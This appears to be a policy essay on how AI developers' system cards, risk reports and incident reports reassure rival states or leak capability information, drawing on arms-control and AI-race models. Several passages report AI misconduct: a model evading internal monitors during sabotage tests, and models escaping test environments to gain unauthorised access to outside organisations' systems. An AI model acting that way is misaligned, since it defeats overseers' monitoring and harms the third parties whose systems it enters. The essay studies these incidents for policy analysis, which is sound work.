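# AI Disclosures Between Rival States: Reassurance and the Leakage of Capability Information

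## What AI developers disclose and how a rival state reads it

AI developers, meaning the companies and laboratories that train the most capable AI models, publish test results, risk assessments, safety rules and accounts of their own accidents. They write mainly for customers, researchers and regulators at home, but foreign governments can read the same documents. A rival state (a government that competes with the developer's home state) has good reason to do so. The documents may reassure a rival that feared others were overtaking or deceiving it. They may also help it speed up its research, pick targets or direct its spies. Both effects have occurred in arms control, and in recent years writers on AI policy, most of them thinking of the United States and China, have asked how much of that history applies to AI.

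The American company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 break-in exercises. In each one, the model receives the source code of a piece of software and must break in and recover a hidden string to prove it succeeded. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, which the software's makers had not known about, so OpenAI withheld the names of the products while it alerted the makers. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached.

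Someone who runs a hospital's computer network would read this as a warning about how quickly attacks can be built. In another exercise, Astra took 29 hours, without expert guidance, to build a working attack on a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. At that speed, a month's delay in installing a security update looks long. The network manager will also want to know whether strangers can buy the same help, and the sections on refusals and misuse monitoring are more useful for that than the score.

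A domestic regulator starts from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model even while only the company's staff use it. The regulator therefore checks for encryption of the saved copies of the model, monitoring of every session in which it uses tools, and an alignment test that can block internal use. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating thoughts into its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to sabotage certain tasks. Because monitoring is one of the safeguards, the regulator would ask follow-up questions.

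We can only infer how a foreign intelligence analyst reads the card. The analyst would probably first note the jump from one target to ten within a model generation, and ask whether the American government holds a version that does not refuse. The card also gives details that bear on OpenAI's own security. OpenAI broke the score down by type of target: four of five runtimes (programs that execute other programs' code), five of fourteen file parsers, and one of three egress proxies (gatekeepers that filter what leaves a network). It based these targets on its own internal systems, and it explained that containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines stand behind the runtimes. This gives a service that hopes to steal the model a rough outline of OpenAI's defenses. Any competent service would have assumed such layers anyway, but the outline is of no use to the hospital's network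 manager.

The same card could leave the analyst alarmed or fairly calm. OpenAI's experts reported working attacks on a hardened operating-system kernel as well as on the browser. The security company Irregular, which tested the model separately, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges against 34 for Sol, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes overall that these abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular worked without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, which may account for some of the difference. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, recommends that governments monitor rivals in this way so that they notice when one nears a dangerous threshold. It also warns that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. The analyst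 cannot work out from a result of ten targets out of 22 how many foreign systems are in danger.

### The documents

System cards now accompany most major releases, and they go out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra below the "High" level for AI self-improvement, its category for models that can speed up AI research. By November, the blogger thezvi was reviewing the card for Astra's successor in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That successor was the first model OpenAI had released externally at the High level. A rival state that compares successive cards can estimate how fast a developer's models are improving as well as how capable they are.

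A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capability levels trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers report against these rules in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 credits the model with capabilities relating to the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not of novel ones. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports that cover several models at once. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the scope of redactions and on models it has not released.

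Incident reports describe failures. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Third-party evaluations, such as Irregular's, come from outside testers who are given access by the developer, often before a model's release.

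The public may see only a summary of what developers file with regulators, or nothing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses developers' public frameworks alongside the private reports they owe under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It recommends high-level summaries for the public and sensitive material for trusted third parties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that developers can give government sensitive commercial information at little risk, provided that the government keeps it secure. A foreign intelligence service that wants a full filing has to steal it or wait for someone to publish it.

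### Reassurance, leakage and three harms

Reassurance means reducing a rival state's fear that someone is overtaking, deceiving or threatening it. A disclosure does this only if the rival believes it and finds it less frightening than what it had assumed. A government that believes the Critical rating may well become more afraid, and a comforting card has no effect if the rival government doesn't trust it.

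Leakage is information, stated in a disclosure or inferred from it, that improves a rival's research, targeting or espionage. It can save the rival's engineers work by revealing that a goal is achievable or a method works. It can show the rival's armed forces or hackers what to attack, such as a data centre or software with an unpatched vulnerability. It can also show the rival's intelligence service what is worth stealing, where it is kept, and who or what guards it.

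One disclosure can be harmless in one of these ways and harmful in another. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a more specialised model in November 2026, with access limited to vetted customers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company reported 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A rival's AI engineers learn little from this about how to train such a model, but its hackers learn which two products had many exploitable flaws when Mozilla had only begun to release fixes. OpenAI had withheld product names in its disclosure about Astra two months earlier.

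A disclosure that frightens a rival into spending more does real harm, but it isn't leakage as defined here because it passes on no know-how. The remedy also differs, since cutting detail may leave the rival more frightened. The definition also excludes know-how that rivals take without reading any disclosure. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts to distil its models, which means training another model on their outputs. A developer that published nothing but still sold access would face the same problem.

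### Six kinds of content

What a rival state gains from a disclosure depends more on the kind of information than on the type of document. Nearly everything developers disclose falls into six kinds: that a capability exists, how strong it is, how the developer obtained it, where and with what resources it did so, which safeguards apply, and what went wrong.

Some disclosures reveal that a capability exists. Anthropic's August risk report revealed two unreleased successors to its model Claude Mythos 5, and SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that staff were using the stronger one heavily. If developers regularly disclose such models, a rival has less reason to suspect hidden ones. But its laboratories also learn that an advance is possible, which is often the most useful single fact in research, and its spies learn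 that there is something new to steal. Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year was of this kind, as was OpenAI's notice of 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the still unreleased Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the reason as transparency towards safety and security specialists and the public, which presumably includes foreign governments.

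Published measurements of a model's capabilities can reassure a rival state when they show limits. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, which is some comfort to a government that fears runaway self-improvement. But a rival can also use scores to judge how far behind it is and to set targets for its engineers. Scores can also be too high or too low. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another that it recalled from training. OpenAI also treats its evaluations in general as a lower bound on what the model could do, and a worried rival will assume the model is more capable than its scores show.

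Developers publish least about how they obtained a model's capabilities, where leakage would be most direct. The training section of the Astra card is a few lines about diverse data, filtering and reinforcement learning, too little for a competitor to rebuild anything. Elsewhere the card gives small details, for instance that changes to the mix of pre-training data were part of what improved the model's alignment. More detail on method would add little reassurance, since a rival mostly fears what the model can do, but it might help outside experts judge whether a claim is plausible.

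**Location and resources.** Data-centre sites, chip counts and power supply are close to what arms inspectors traditionally count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for disclosing them so that a US-led allied project could assure adversaries that no secret clusters or training runs exist. It rejects letting an adversary into the project because of the risk of espionage and theft. However, a site list complete enough to rule out secret clusters would also show saboteurs where to strike. System cards contain almost none of this information, though the Astra card includes a test on writing code for OpenAI's "first-party hardware", which confirms that the company has its own hardware.

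**Which safeguards apply.** A rival state benefits if American models refuse to help terrorists and stay under control, so it should welcome news that safeguards work. But describing the safeguards also helps intruders prepare for them, especially if the description is detailed. Intruders gain nothing from learning that OpenAI encrypts its saved models, whereas many could exploit the blind spots of a particular monitor. Safety methods can also have commercial and military value, since training an agent to resist hijacking makes it better for any purpose.

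When an AI model breaks into a computer abroad, the victim's government has to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or a deliberate operation. A prompt and believable incident report can settle that question, so the case for reassurance looks strongest here. But the report will also show which containment failed. Anthropic began a review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A foreign intelligence service could just as easily use such a report to learn where laboratories are careless.

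### Confidence-building measures

The idea that disclosure might steady relations between rivals predates AI. A confidence-building measure, such as a notification, a hotline or a data exchange, lowers the risk of conflict by misjudgement without limiting arms. In arms control, by contrast, states agree not to develop, field or use certain weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same distinction between transparency and cooperation, on the one hand, and agreed limits and reductions, on the other. A system card does not impose limits, and OpenAI released Astra on the same day that it rated it Critical.

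The idea of confidence-building measures for AI goes back to two texts. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew on Cold War precedents. The Cuban Missile Crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies, and in 1975 the Helsinki conference formalised the concept. CNAS sorted the measures into four areas: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, rules of the road for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. It acknowledged that border agreements between China and India failed to prevent the clashes of 2020, although both sides mostly refrained from using firearms, as the agreements required. The paper dealt with armed forces, whose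 spending on AI it called relatively modest, and hardly mentioned commercial laboratories.

They became central two years later, when OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on the models companies were building. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) listed system cards alongside crisis hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks, joint testing exercises and shared evaluations. They argued that cards make capabilities visible without the research details that would let someone reverse-engineer the model. They also thought safety research was separate enough from performance research for rivals to cooperate on safety while withholding performance work. Much of the hope for disclosing safety information without leaking capabilities depends on that separation, but the test of training against hijacking suggests the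 two kinds of research are less separate than the workshop assumed.

Workshop participants also saw the main weakness: outsiders have trouble verifying what a card contains, and adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A channel does not help if one side declines to use it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defense secretary.

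A later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China open secure lines between senior officials and exchange information before they negotiate any ban on large training runs, so that neither mistakes rapid progress for a sign of imminent aggression. The plan assumes that these exchanges will reassure both states and that the harm from the information they give away will be tolerable.

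It isn't safe to assume, without evidence, that disclosure reassures a rival state or that it leaks capability information. Evidence of reassurance would be a rival government changing its view or its conduct because of something a developer published. This is hard to observe, since a panic that disclosure prevented leaves no record. Leakage should be easier to trace in a rival's products, attacks or thefts, though a laboratory that copied a published idea might have found it anyway. It is also unclear whether a rival can learn enough to be less afraid but too little to gain an advantage. The six kinds of content probably differ in these respects, and much of the practical argument over what to publish depends on how much they differ.

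## Why openness can block an agreement between rivals

How to reassure a rival without strengthening it is an old question in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a formal model of this problem, and writers on AI agreements have since used the model.

Arms races are expensive, and two states could in principle agree on the balance of power that a race would produce and keep the money. They seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret, but a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that the problem is what else inspectors learn. Those who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also expose what an adversary could exploit. They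 trace it through Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors, the disarmament talks between the world wars, and the Cold War.

### How the model works

Two states divide a disputed stake, worth 1 in every period, over an endless run of periods. One of them, the arming state, can build up its forces. The other, the monitor, wants to know whether it is doing so. Each period has four steps:

1. The monitor either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or proposes a division of the stake. "Conflict" covers any costly response, from invasion and sabotage to sanctions or an arms build-up of the monitor's own.
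2. The arming state opens itself to monitoring or stays closed. It then accepts the proposal or rejects it, and a rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. Success is obvious to everyone and improves the arming state's bargaining position for good. After a failure it can try again next period.
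4. The monitor gets a signal if it has detected an investment. It may miss one, but there are no false alarms.

The monitor can use only unilateral monitoring against a closed state, meaning spies, intercepted communications and satellite images, and it detects an investment with probability $\tau_c$. It can also use cooperative monitoring against an open state, which raises the probability to $\tau_o$. Coe and Vaynman count inspections, overflights and reports that the arming state volunteers as cooperative monitoring. They warn that a rival may infer from such reports things they leave out. Under their definition of cooperative monitoring, a system card looks like a mild form of openness.

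Openness also changes what each state can expect from a conflict. Call the monitor A and the arming state B. While B is closed, conflict is worth $W_c^A$ to A and $W_c^B$ to B. While B is open, conflict is worth $W_o^A \geq W_c^A$ to A and $W_o^B \leq W_c^B$ to B. Once B has armed successfully, conflict is worth $W_n^B$ to B, which is more than $W_c^B$ or $W_o^B$.

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests whenever it can, and the monitor either tolerates this or fights. The monitor already knows about the arming, so the arming state stays closed only to avoid giving the monitor an edge in a conflict.

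### The transparency and security requirements

In a deal, the arming state promises not to arm, and the monitor gives it a larger share of the stake in return. The deal collapses if the monitor catches it cheating. When the arming state stays closed, Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition for a deal as

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,(W_n^B-V^B)$$

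The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance that an investment succeeds times the improvement over $V^B$ (what the arming state gets after a collapse), minus the cost of investing. The factor $\delta < 1$ discounts the next period's payoffs. On the left, $S$ is the surplus, the value a deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict. The square brackets hold the chance that a cheating state forfeits its reward. This happens if the investment succeeds, since everyone then sees it, or if it fails and the monitor detects it.

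The inequality holds once detection is good enough relative to the temptation to arm. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of detection the transparency requirement. It rises when a state can arm quickly or gains a lot by arming. If spies and satellites can meet it, the two states can make a "closed" deal without letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman expect the requirement to be easier to meet for warships, which are large and look unlike merchant ships, than for cyber weapons of similar importance.

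Where unilateral monitoring falls short, the arming state has to open up, and Proposition 3 sets two conditions. The inequality above must hold with $\tau_o$ in place of $\tau_c$. If openness has made conflict the monitor's best answer to cheating, the open conflict values also replace the earlier collapse values. In addition, the deal must satisfy

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

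This is the security requirement. The right-hand side is the value of the whole stake over time. The left-hand side contains the value of each state's best way of breaking the deal openly. The monitor can use what it has learned to start a conflict, which is worth $W_o^A$. The arming state can refuse further monitoring and then arm, falling back on $V_c^B$, its value without a deal, if the first attempt fails. (The 1 is the current period's stake, which the two states have already divided by the time the arming state can cheat.) If these options add up to more than the stake is worth, no division can satisfy both states. Greater openness raises $W_o^A$, so beyond some level of openness the monitor would rather exploit what it knows than keep the deal.

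If openness did not put the arming state at a military disadvantage, conflict would be worth the same to each state whether the arming state was open or closed. The security requirement would then always be met, since two states without a deal cannot get more than the whole stake between them. The arming state could meet the remaining transparency requirement by opening further. Coe and Vaynman conclude in Corollary 2 that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitor would see any cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. It would therefore risk nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of the race. The proof assumes that periods are short enough for a single attempt at arming to be cheap and unlikely to succeed. That assumption is less safe for a technology in which one training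 run might produce a large jump in capability.

When openness weakens a state militarily, an open deal is possible only if the lowest level of detection that provides enough transparency is no higher than the highest level compatible with the state's security. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and both monitor, which is closer to the relationship between the United States and China. A deal in which both open up then fails if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either state.

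### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. The discount factor is 0.9, so the whole stake is worth 10 over time. An attempt at arming lowers the arming state's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. Unilateral monitoring detects an attempt with probability 0.1. Conflict is worth 5 to the monitor. It is worth 3 to the arming state before it has armed and 7 afterward.

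Without a deal, these states fight. The arming state would need at least 4.84 from a peace in which it kept trying to arm, and the monitor would need at least 5, which it can get by fighting. These amounts total 9.84, but the peace is worth only 9.73 after the cost of arming. Fighting leaves the monitor with 5 and the arming state with 3, so a deal would save the two states a combined 2. A closed deal fails because the expected penalty for cheating, 0.67, is smaller than the gain from cheating, 0.98.

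Now suppose the arming state becomes more open, and each unit of extra detection transfers an amount $g$ of conflict value from the arming state to the monitor. At $g=2$, for example, raising detection from 0.1 to 0.5 transfers 0.8 to the monitor.

| Value lost per unit of extra detection ($g$) | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection that is safe | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
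| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Barely |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | No |

In this example, the security requirement allows at most about 0.91 of conflict value to shift from one state to the other. At $g=1$, even perfect detection stays under that limit. The detection needed also rises with $g$, because exposure lowers what the arming state can expect from a conflict, so successful arming becomes a bigger improvement. At $g=2$ a deal is possible in theory, but the negotiators would have to set the chance of detection to within two percentage points, which no real inspection agency could do. No deal is possible once $g$ passes about 2.05.

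### Where AI falls

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when a capability is small, quick to produce or similar to a civilian product, because monitoring it takes more intrusive inspection. Inspections also pose a greater security risk when other secrets are close by, as they are at a military base. The risk is lower in a country with a free press, where civilian firms run the sites.

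In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) turned these observations into two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions have separate development routes, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways, and how long conversion takes. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on how many jobs it does and how cheaply people can adopt it. In the example, both scales affect $g$. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors must search more thoroughly for the same chance of detection, and if the technology is widely used, each inspection shows them more.

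| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects (long-range missiles from about 1970) | Deals with few or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Deals with intrusive inspections (nuclear material) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapon technologies and found five cases in the dead zone. Only one of the five had produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

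They expect AI to land in the dead zone too. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and states will resist showing that code because the same technology is used in so much else. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly compares AI to electricity and early computers, whose use a bystander cannot see. *AI and International Security*, written for OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), also describes a highly integrated technology, one that affects deterrence, the resources behind national power and states' ability to understand their surroundings.

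The 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied do not include AI. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, partly because including them would have made their theory look stronger than it is. Their conclusion about AI is therefore a prediction by analogy, though a reasonable one.

The verdict also covers AI as a whole, and the computers that train AI models are easier to watch than the models. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks applies the two scales to these computers. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical plant that needs power, cooling and a supply chain, all of which make it easier to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. A rival could therefore use its own monitoring to learn that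 a big cluster exists, without harming the other side's security.

It is much harder to establish what the cluster is doing. The War on the Rocks article points out that the same machines may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that any trained expert can check, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system in advance. Sending inspectors inside carries the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), inspectors certifying how much computing power a site holds could also learn which hardware it uses, where that hardware is vulnerable and what security systems protect it. Developers also guard the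 design of their models, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that several cryptographic methods for proving facts about a model still reveal its architecture.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing a dead zone should agree on behaviour instead of capabilities. Such an agreement might forbid certain uses of AI against another state, and the victim could observe a breach without inspecting anyone's laboratory. However, nobody could respond until the damage was done. Under such an agreement, incident reports would matter more than capability scores, since they help a victim tell a breach from an accident.

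### Company reports are a different kind of openness

The model is about a state that opens itself up to prove it is keeping a promise. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra counts as a voluntary report, but most of the other conditions are missing.

The United States has made no deal with China to keep its companies below some level of cyber capability, so the card cannot show that anyone is complying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor assumes that the other side is arming if there is no deal, so a report that confirms this does not reassure it. A real government, however, may imagine something worse than the truth, and a card could correct it. The model leaves out this kind of reassurance because its monitor is never wrong about how strong its rival is or what an arms programme could achieve.

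A card is also much weaker than an inspection. Inspectors can choose where to look, within agreed limits, but a developer chooses which tests to run and which results to print. A card therefore gives the rival less proof, and probably less information of military use. Coe and Vaynman assume that owners will release any information whose release helps them, with or without a deal. Applied to companies, this suggests that they freely publish mostly information they lose little by sharing. An agreement would have to cover the rest, such as unreleased models, training methods and the use of particular clusters, where the trade-off is likely to be worse than experience with system cards suggests.

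In the model, one actor decides whether to disclose and bears the consequences, and it would never disclose without a deal. American developers publish cards without one, and if a card helps a foreign intelligence service, the harm falls largely on the government and on the people whose systems the service attacks. A company may also refuse access that its government would grant, because it worries mainly about competitors. Vaynman and Volpe found this in the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, when industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman's point that civilian sites are safer to inspect holds for AI only to the extent that the laboratories do no military or intelligence work on site.

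A state cannot take back what it has published. In the model, the arming state can close itself again, which ends the monitor's advantage. Even with inspections, some of that advantage would remain, because inspectors remember what they saw. A rival also keeps any published training method or description of a laboratory's defences, although the defences may change. A careful government would therefore hesitate longer before opening up than the model implies, but once the information was out, it would have less to gain from breaking a deal by ending access.

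Public reports may fit the model better as part of the background. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor unilaterally, and regular publication by companies would add to what a rival can see without cooperation. If publication in the worked example raised unaided detection from 0.1 to 0.35 without any military disadvantage, the two states could make a deal with no inspections at all. But today's system cards would contribute little, because they describe the models a company has chosen to report on, while a rival checking for cheating wants to know about the others. Openness is also uneven between rivals. During the Cold War, the United States believed its general openness put it at a disadvantage to the more secretive Soviet Union, so it favoured inspections while Moscow resisted them.

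### Would the stakes justify more exposure?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept most of this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence, which they define as AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue against proposals for a crash American programme to build it before China does. Such proposals assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if this is true, a race is intolerably dangerous because rivals may attack the programme before it finishes, the developer may lose control of the system, and the few people who command it could overwhelm their own country's democracy.

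They therefore think a superintelligence project would sit at the favourable end of both of Vaynman and Volpe's scales. It would need the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI, and it would have no role in the economy until it succeeded. A state could further reduce the risk of revealing sensitive information by keeping the computers that run its military AI away from the training clusters. They also argue that a treaty would be so valuable that states would accept a relatively high risk of revealing such information.

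The argument about value rests on a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and prefers to race if the other races. In an illustrative set of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance its rival is also holding back. Verification could therefore be quite poor and still work, and poor verification exposes less information.

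This is right about one part of Coe and Vaynman's model. If conflict gets worse for both states, a deal saves more, and both requirements become easier to meet. But higher stakes also make secret success more valuable, which increases the temptation to cheat. Suppose that in the worked example being armed is worth 8 instead of 7, with everything else unchanged. At $g=1$ the range of workable detection shrinks from 0.42–1 to 0.69–0.71, and at $g=2$ no deal is possible. Now suppose that conflict is also worse for both sides, worth 4.5 and 2.5 instead of 5 and 3. Deals become possible again, even at $g=3$, where none was possible before and detection between 0.46 and 0.59 now works.

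The argument depends on whether leaders see superintelligence mainly as a prize or as a danger to whoever builds it. Katzke and Futerman assume the second by giving the lone racer a payoff of only 2. If a government expected more than 10 from winning alone, it would race whatever its rival did, and better verification could not persuade it to stop unless it also expected to lose the prize if detected. Some official opinion leans that way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the commission has underestimated the dangers, and it may have. But leaders decide whether to accept exposure based on their own beliefs about superintelligence, and a rival must also trust that those beliefs will last.

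The claim that a superintelligence project would be separate from civilian AI has also become harder to defend. The most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, come from companies that sell them. If superintelligence developed from these products, its training would use commercial clusters and methods, and inspectors would see both. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power for it. Their argument that states could separate sensitive military computing from the clusters open to inspection is stronger, since this would reduce what inspectors learn without reducing what they can verify. The separation would be expensive, and governments would have to complete it before inspectors arrived.

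Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to exposure under a treaty, where each state gets restraint from the other in return. A developer that publishes more detail on its own gets no promise of restraint, so high stakes alone do not justify the extra leakage.

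## What knowing a rival's strength does to a race: models and laboratory games

A system card gives a rival state a better estimate of American developers' strength, an effect that Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that such knowledge can raise the risk of disaster in a race to build advanced AI.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

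A team that knows a rival is just ahead can overtake it by giving up a little safety. The rival expects this and gives up some of its own, and both keep cutting until neither would gain by cutting more. A team that knows nothing about the others has less reason to cut safety, because it may already be well ahead or hopelessly behind. Armstrong and colleagues found the race safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. But they also found that the race can be safer when all teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, if the teams don't much mind losing to one another and cutting corners on safety matters more than skill.

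### A model with luck in it

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, two states race for a dangerous military technology. State $i$ has a research capability $x_i$, which it cannot change during the race. Capabilities are independent random draws, spread evenly between 0 and an upper limit $\mu$. The state chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which leaves it with a performance of $k_i = x_i - s_i$. Its chance of winning is

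$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

The decisiveness of the race, $m$, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if $m=1$, 65% if $m=6$ and 88% if $m=20$.

A state that wins and avoids disaster gets 1, and a disaster gives both states 0. A state whose rival wins safely gets $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival wins instead of itself. At an enmity of 1, a state regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster. Putting these together, state $i$ expects

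$$u_i = s_i\Pr(i \text{ wins}) + (1-\eta)\,s_j\Pr(j \text{ wins})$$

Cutting safety makes a state more likely to win but makes winning worth less. How far a state cuts depends on what it knows, and Emery-Xu and colleagues solve their model of the race under three conditions. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability. With private information, each knows only its own, as in a race between secret programmes. With public information, each knows both capabilities, because the states have published everything or spied successfully.

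Moving from private to public information about capability has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less hard, since the laggard can't win by cutting corners and the leader doesn't need to. States that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply. Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness, enmity and how much capability varies.

### When the better performer always wins

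The trade-off is easiest to follow when decisiveness is infinite and luck plays no part, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Take public information first. Call the gap between the leader's capability and the laggard's $\Delta$. The laggard can overtake by setting its own safety slightly below the leader's safety minus $\Delta$, but a win at such low safety may be worth less to it than losing to a careful leader. Losing is worth $1-\eta$ times the leader's safety. The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can while leaving the laggard no reason to overtake. It can have a safety level of $s$ as long as $s-\Delta$ is no greater than $(1-\eta)s$, which means $s$ can go up to $\Delta/\eta$. The two states choose

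$$s_{\text{leader}}=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right),\qquad s_{\text{laggard}}=(1-\eta)\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

With private information, a state can respond only to its own capability $x$, and it chooses

$$s(x)=\min\left(1,\frac{x}{1+\eta}\right)$$

A strong state can be careful because it knows it will probably win, while a weak state takes risks because it knows it can win only against another weak state.

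With an enmity of 0.9, the same disclosure can do opposite things to different pairs of states:

| Capabilities of the two states | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.5 | 0% | 44% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 21% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 68% | 89% |

In the top row, two strong states are complacent until they learn how close they are. In the middle row, the leader cuts corners because it fears a rival that turns out to be no threat, and publication removes both the fear and the risk. In the bottom row, two weak states are already reckless and become more so when they learn that they are almost level.

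Averaging over all possible pairs gives the overall risk. Under private information it is $(1+\eta)^2/3\mu^2$ once $\mu$ is at least $1+\eta$. Under public information it is $\eta/\mu-\eta^2/3\mu^2$ once $\mu$ is at least $\eta$. With the enmity still at 0.9, the formulas for the three conditions give:

| Upper limit of capability ($\mu$) | No information | Private information | Public information |
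|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 64.9% | 63.0% |
| 1.44 | 20.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 30.1% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 13.4% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.8% | 16.9% |

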